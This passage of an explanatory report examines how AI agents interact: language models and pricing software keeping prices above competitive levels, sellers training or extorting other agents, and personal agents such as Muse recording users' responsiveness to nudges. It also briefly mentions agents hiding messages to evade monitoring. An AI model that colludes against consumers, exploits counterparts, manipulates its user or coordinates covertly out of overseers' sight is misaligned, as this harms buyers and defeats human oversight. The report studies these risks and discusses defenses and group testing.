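Sellers in real markets will often use different models. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model and one told to focus on the short term | 10% |
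| One model with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. Lee found that this depends on which models are involved. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 92%, higher than either model achieved alone, while markets with one seller of each of the four models averaged 2%. The findings on patience also appear to conflict. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices didn't fall. Keppo and colleagues gave a much clearer instruction by varying the length of time over which a model was to maximise profit.

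Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to the market. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that were given the full price history and set one price per round kept prices high when competing with each other, even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Models that were given only summaries of past results, and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price.

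### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, dates when a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly. Most of the breaks occurred around 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner might buy it because local competition is changing, and that change could affect margins by itself. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station. A decision at headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt but is less likely to reflect conditions near that station.

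Adopting pricing software didn't raise margins at stations with no local competitor. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose if both did. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28%. Clark and Ershov (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023) add that margins rose more in more competitive markets. The pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition. If it had done so just by tracking demand or costs better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

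The design can't show how margins rose, because the researchers saw only the stations' prices, not their software, and couldn't force a price cut and watch the response. The software at both stations may have learned to punish undercutting, but simpler software that quickly matches a rival's price could also make undercutting pointless. If both stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, a possibility that Clark and Ershov discuss. The estimate also assumes that headquarters made no other changes at the same time that affected local margins.

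The study's main contribution is evidence about software that firms bought and kept using with real customers. The German results make it harder to dismiss algorithmic collusion as a product of unrealistic training times, but they don't confirm that Q-learning or anything like it was responsible. The 28% rise in margins is also modest compared with Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, where the margin nearly doubles between the competitive and monopoly prices, although the German stations may not have started from competitive prices.

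Results differ most for markets where only one seller uses an algorithm. In Germany, margins didn't rise when only one of two competing stations used one, whereas Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that one learning algorithm can be enough to produce high prices if the other seller prices sensibly in response. The theorem may not apply to the German case, since the station may not have used a no-regret learner and its competitor may not have responded in the way the theorem requires.

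### The legal position at the end of 2026

Competition law usually targets agreements between sellers, which makes shared software easier to challenge than separate programs that each learn to charge high prices. The US Justice Department applies existing law to both old and new technology. Daniel Glad, a senior official there, said in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Glad later urged companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

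The department's best-known case of this kind is against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. The case concerns competitors sharing information. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court allowed a group of states to continue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports a similar accusation against petrol stations, in a proposed class action alleging that operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices.

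If two programs learn independently to charge high prices, there may be no agreement for a court to find. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain such programs and test them in a simulated market, which isn't possible with human managers. A test for punishment alone would miss the strategies that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe. Looking for the seller that raised prices could also mislead authorities, because in Lee's mixed markets Gemini opened with the highest price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that undercut it.

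## What the results imply for the safety of interacting agents

In most of the experiments, the same researchers built the agents and designed the games. But in the autumn of 2026, millions of people began using personal agents that buy, book and write on their behalf. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's agent, after a month and a half. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 opened them to those paying $20. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects.

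Some of this work is close to bargaining. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a dot finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The internet provider or the shop may have an agent too. Piche and colleagues point out that developers are already building infrastructure for language-model agents to deal with each other, potentially across organisations.

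### What these agents learn

A language model without stored memory, like those in Affonso's games, adapts only within a conversation, whereas dots and Muse keep information between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with what ChatGPT remembers about its user and learns how the user likes to work. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, adds that dots keep learning from feedback.

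TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, from an analysis of the agent's internal instructions, that Muse updates files every hour on its user and on people the user has mentioned or exchanged messages with, including people who don't use Muse. The files record disputes, shared interests and the kinds of prompt that the user responds to. The instructions also refer to "shared lessons" through which Muse agents teach each other. Meta told TIME that it removes identifying details from these lessons and uses them to improve the product, and that the lessons don't pass directly from one user's agent to another's.

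Both agents therefore learn between conversations, but mainly about their users. There is no sign so far that either learns to bargain from the shops and agents it deals with, or that either company updates a model's weights after individual encounters.

### Steering an agent that learns

When an agent learns from another party's behaviour, that party can train it. The ShapeLLM shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues pushed a learning model's payoff below that of constant defection. It also exploited learners in Chicken and in matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses. DUOS did much the same to simple learners, using a rule it had learned in advance.

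This requires the target to keep learning from the interaction and the two parties to meet many times. In ShapeLLM, each of the shaper's updates used 500 rounds of play, and training lasted 200 to 300 epochs. No household deals with its internet provider that often. But the provider deals with many households, and if their agents run on the same model, the provider's agent can gather experience across all of them. The households' agents wouldn't have to learn, since Piche and colleagues trained a small model to exploit a much larger one whose weights never changed.

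The provider may not always face the same model. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power. This makes it harder for the provider to recognise which model it is facing, but with only a few models in use, it would probably slow the provider down rather than stop it.

Developers can reply that they already plan for hostile counterparts. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) explains that Meta designed its agent, Muse, assuming that someone may attack it through the data it reads. Everything Muse does in the outside world passes through a separate program that it can't override. Meta also offers up to $130,000 to anyone who finds a successful prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads) affecting one user.

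These measures limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but a seller can steer an agent without hidden instructions. For example, the seller could give small discounts to agents that accept quickly, then gradually withdraw the discounts once quick acceptance has become a habit. Every message would be an ordinary offer. A better reply to the concern about steering is that a person still sees the bill and can overrule the agent, a check that was absent from the experiments.

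An agent can also steer its user. One example in Muse's instructions reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Many users would welcome a reminder that works, but an agent with a reason to promote a purchase could use the same record. TIME found instructions to collect this information, which is not evidence that Muse has misused it.

### When both sides commit to extortion

Suppose two companies each choose a strategy for their agent and can't change it afterwards. The options are unconditional cooperation and Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy with a factor of 3. The table gives the row company's average payoff under the conventional values.

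| | Other company cooperates | Other company extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1.91 |
| **Extort** | 3.73 | 1 |

The choice between extorting and cooperating is a game of Chicken. Each company does best by extorting a cooperator and cooperating with an extortioner, so each gains by committing to extortion first and making sure the other knows. If they choose at the same time, the symmetric equilibrium has each company extorting with probability 4/9. There is then about a 20% chance that both extort, and the average payoff is 2.52 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Learning can also lead to mutual extortion, as it did when two LOLA agents that looked too far ahead each tried to extort the other.

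*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on such failures between much more capable systems. Clifton worries that two systems could each do what their owners want and still end up in a disastrous conflict. Better ways to make commitments could make both promises and threats more believable. One idea in the agenda is to give an agent a "surrogate goal" by making it care about preventing some harmless event as much as it cares about its owner's real interests. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent can then threaten to cause the harmless event, and carrying out that threat does little damage.

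The argument for mutual loss depends heavily on which commitments are available. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither owner gains by submitting a different program. The companies in the table could also choose one of Chen and Fu's unbending strategies, against which extortion lowers the extortioner's own score.

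This inference needs more conditions than the one about steering. The parties must meet repeatedly, each must be able to commit and to recognise the other's commitment, and neither can have a good alternative. Shopping rarely meets all these conditions. A company's agent may have no authority to offer a discount, which is a real commitment, but the customer can usually buy elsewhere, and the company can change its policy if it loses sales. The conditions are more likely to hold when neither party can easily switch to someone else, as when an insurer and a customer dispute a claim.

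### Cooperation at someone else's expense

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that AI researchers should work on cooperation directly. They divided the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. They also acknowledged that agents that cooperate well may exclude or exploit outsiders, and that the same skills can help an agent deceive or coerce.

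The pricing studies are the clearest example. Q-learners and language models have kept prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and margins at German petrol stations rose where two competing stations had both adopted pricing software. To keep prices high, sellers need to meet repeatedly and see each other's prices, which is normal online, but they don't need to make commitments or keep learning once prices have risen. This inference has more support from real markets than the other three.

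Personal agents might undo some of this by comparing every price, so that a seller who undercuts wins many more customers. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller facing a monopoly price earns 41.2 by undercutting as profitably as possible, 33.7 by matching it, and 22.3 once both sellers compete. If each seller responds to a price cut by competing forever, high prices are stable when the discount factor δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or 0.40. If shopping agents send every customer to the cheaper seller, a small price cut doubles a seller's profit for one round, competition then reduces it to zero, and the threshold rises to 0.50. Sellers that update their prices daily have a δ far above 0.50, so high prices could remain stable even then.

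So price comparison alone shouldn't make collusion impossible, but it could make collusion harder to learn. In a market of this kind studied by Bichler and colleagues, most pairs of standard learning algorithms reached competitive prices, although language models with the full price history did not.

The person harmed may also be one of the agents' own users. If a buyer's agent tries to be fair to the seller's agent, the buyer may pay more than necessary. A more serious version of this problem is hidden coordination, in which agents evade monitoring by concealing messages in ordinary communication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, lists it as a failure mode.

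### Safe alone, harmful in company

Piche and colleagues mention language-model crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites. Together, the crawlers sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down. None of them had to be hostile for this to happen, and one crawler alone might have done no harm.

Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests per second and each crawler sends at most 10. The site is safe with 100 crawlers, but 101 could overload it, so testing a single crawler can't show whether its limit is low enough. This problem can arise when agents use the same resource at the same time, as many already do. They don't need to meet repeatedly, recognise each other, commit to anything or learn.

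Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers mostly test systems in isolation, even though the systems will interact once in use. They distinguished failures to coordinate among agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and unwanted collusion.

International reports now take a similar position, but in less detail. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back, greatly expanded its treatment of agents and found that interactions between them introduce further risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on the same report to explain that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. For instance, if 50 agents work in sequence and each has a 1% chance of introducing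 an error that nobody catches, the chance of an error-free result is 61%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also raises liability as a problem, because it may be hard to establish when and how a failure among several agents occurred.

The opposing view is that good controls on each agent would be enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes a comment that multi-agent systems are more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. On this view, proper controls on individual systems could deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks, for example. Another expert suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. The crawler example gives some support to both views. A limit on each crawler would have protected the websites, but choosing the limit required knowing how many crawlers there were.

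### Language, contracts and law

Many people doubt that games with two moves tell us much about the safety of interacting agents. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected to treating users of a shared resource as if they were prisoners in separate cells, unable to talk to each other or change the rules. She studied farmers, herders and fishers who could do both, and found that some had managed shared water or pasture for centuries by agreeing on rules, watching each other and penalising offenders. Other communities failed, so she did not conclude that talking always works, but the standard model would not have predicted the successes.

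Personal agents can also explain what they want, ask for a written offer and check a seller's reputation, and consumer law covers their purchases. An enforceable contract can remove the dilemma. With the conventional payoffs, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. A fine of more than 2 points for each defection therefore makes cooperation the best reply to either move, without any need for repetition or punishment by the other player.

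However, someone has to detect the defection. If a court learns of only one breach in ten, the fine must be more than 20 points. Small breaches, such as a slightly misleading description, may not be worth taking to court.

The models in Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split game learned to demand every coin even though they could talk to each other. But they had no reputation outside the game and nobody to enforce an agreement, so the result may not hold for agents that have either.

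In the grid-world experiments, a larger neural network had opposite effects on cooperation in Gathering and Wolfpack, so a table of payoffs isn't enough to predict what more capable agents will do. This is another reason to doubt that results from the prisoner's dilemma apply to agents in use. The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out the user, who can pause an agent at any time.

The games are probably a poor guide to most ordinary purchases, where both parties are identifiable and the law provides remedies. They should be a better guide where no enforceable agreement exists. Rival sellers are the obvious example, because the law forbids them from contracting to cooperate on prices, and some pricing programs keep prices high without a contract. Crawlers owned by different companies are another example, because they have no contract with each other about how much traffic to send.

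### Limiting what agents learn from counterparts

The most direct protection against steering is to prevent an agent from learning from the parties it bargains with. A developer could keep the agent's weights fixed and exclude past negotiations from its memory and from any lessons it shares. But the agent then couldn't learn which sellers are dishonest.

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt during a conversation, and Weis and colleagues' extortioners exploited this. A limit that the user sets, such as a maximum price, covers more cases than fixing the weights because no counterpart can train it away. In the ShapeLLM game, an agent that defected whenever its average payoff fell below 1 would have avoided nearly all of its loss. The same rule wouldn't protect it from an extortioner with a factor of 3, because a fully cooperative partner still averages 1.91.

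### Varied partners and reciprocity

Training with varied partners has produced cooperation more often than training only against copies. Weis and colleagues, for example, found less cooperation when they removed the random memory-one players from training. The method requires few resources and no access to another company's agents. But Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit with COALA-PG, and DUOS still crashed against unfamiliar shapers in Chicken despite varied training.

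Developers can also train agents to punish defection and then forgive it. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and taught new learners to share. Such an agent makes exploitation unprofitable, so it protects both itself and the next agent its partner meets. However, it has to recognise defection reliably, or it will punish accidents. In a group, it may also be unable to punish one member without hurting the rest.

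This remedy also conflicts with the concern about outsiders. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs punished price cuts and then returned to high prices, the same behaviour that makes an agent a good partner in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer therefore can't treat reciprocity as safe in general. It may protect an agent's user in dealings with a supplier but may raise prices for everyone if the other agent is a rival seller.

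### The right to leave

The right to leave rules out exact control of total payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but Kangas gives another game with two moves where such control is still possible. In practice, how useful leaving is depends on what happens to a player afterwards, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Suppose X extorts Y but wants to keep Y as a partner, and Y will leave if it can get a higher average payoff elsewhere. When Y fully cooperates, its average score is (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), where χ is the extortion factor. Setting this score equal to Y's outside payoff gives the highest χ that Y will accept.

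| Y's average payoff elsewhere | Highest factor Y accepts | X's score at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | Up to 4.33 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The right to leave protects against extortion only if the alternative is better than mutual defection, and it prevents extortion entirely if the alternative is as good as mutual cooperation. It is therefore important that users of a personal agent can easily move their data and accounts to another service. According to TIME, users can export a copy of their Muse's files, which may help if another agent can use them.

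Giving only one side the option to leave can make extortion more likely. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski found that people who could replace their partners often used this power to extort them. A large platform with many suppliers has the same power, since it can replace any of them but they can't easily replace it. Easy exit also helps agents that defect once and move on, so new partners need some record of an agent's past behavior.

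### Testing groups of agents

If an agent behaves differently around other agents, developers need to test it with other agents. The Melting Pot tests do this for grid-world agents, and Calvano and colleagues proposed something similar for pricing programs. But according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, most frameworks for managing risks from general-purpose AI provide limited coverage of the problems specific to agents.

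Testers cannot try every combination of models. With 25 models to choose from, as in Affonso's study, there are 593,775 possible groups of six if models can repeat. A reasonable selection would include the most common mixtures, groups made up entirely of copies, and groups with one member trained to exploit the rest. Testers should also vary the size of the group, because it affected which model spread in Huynh and colleagues' simulations.

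Testing a group also requires competing companies to work together, because a developer rarely has access to a rival's training methods or the rewards its agents receive. The developer can still run its own agent against a rival's released one and observe the moves, but the results may not last. Cooperation fell so sharply between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini that replacing one model in a group could make earlier test results outdated.
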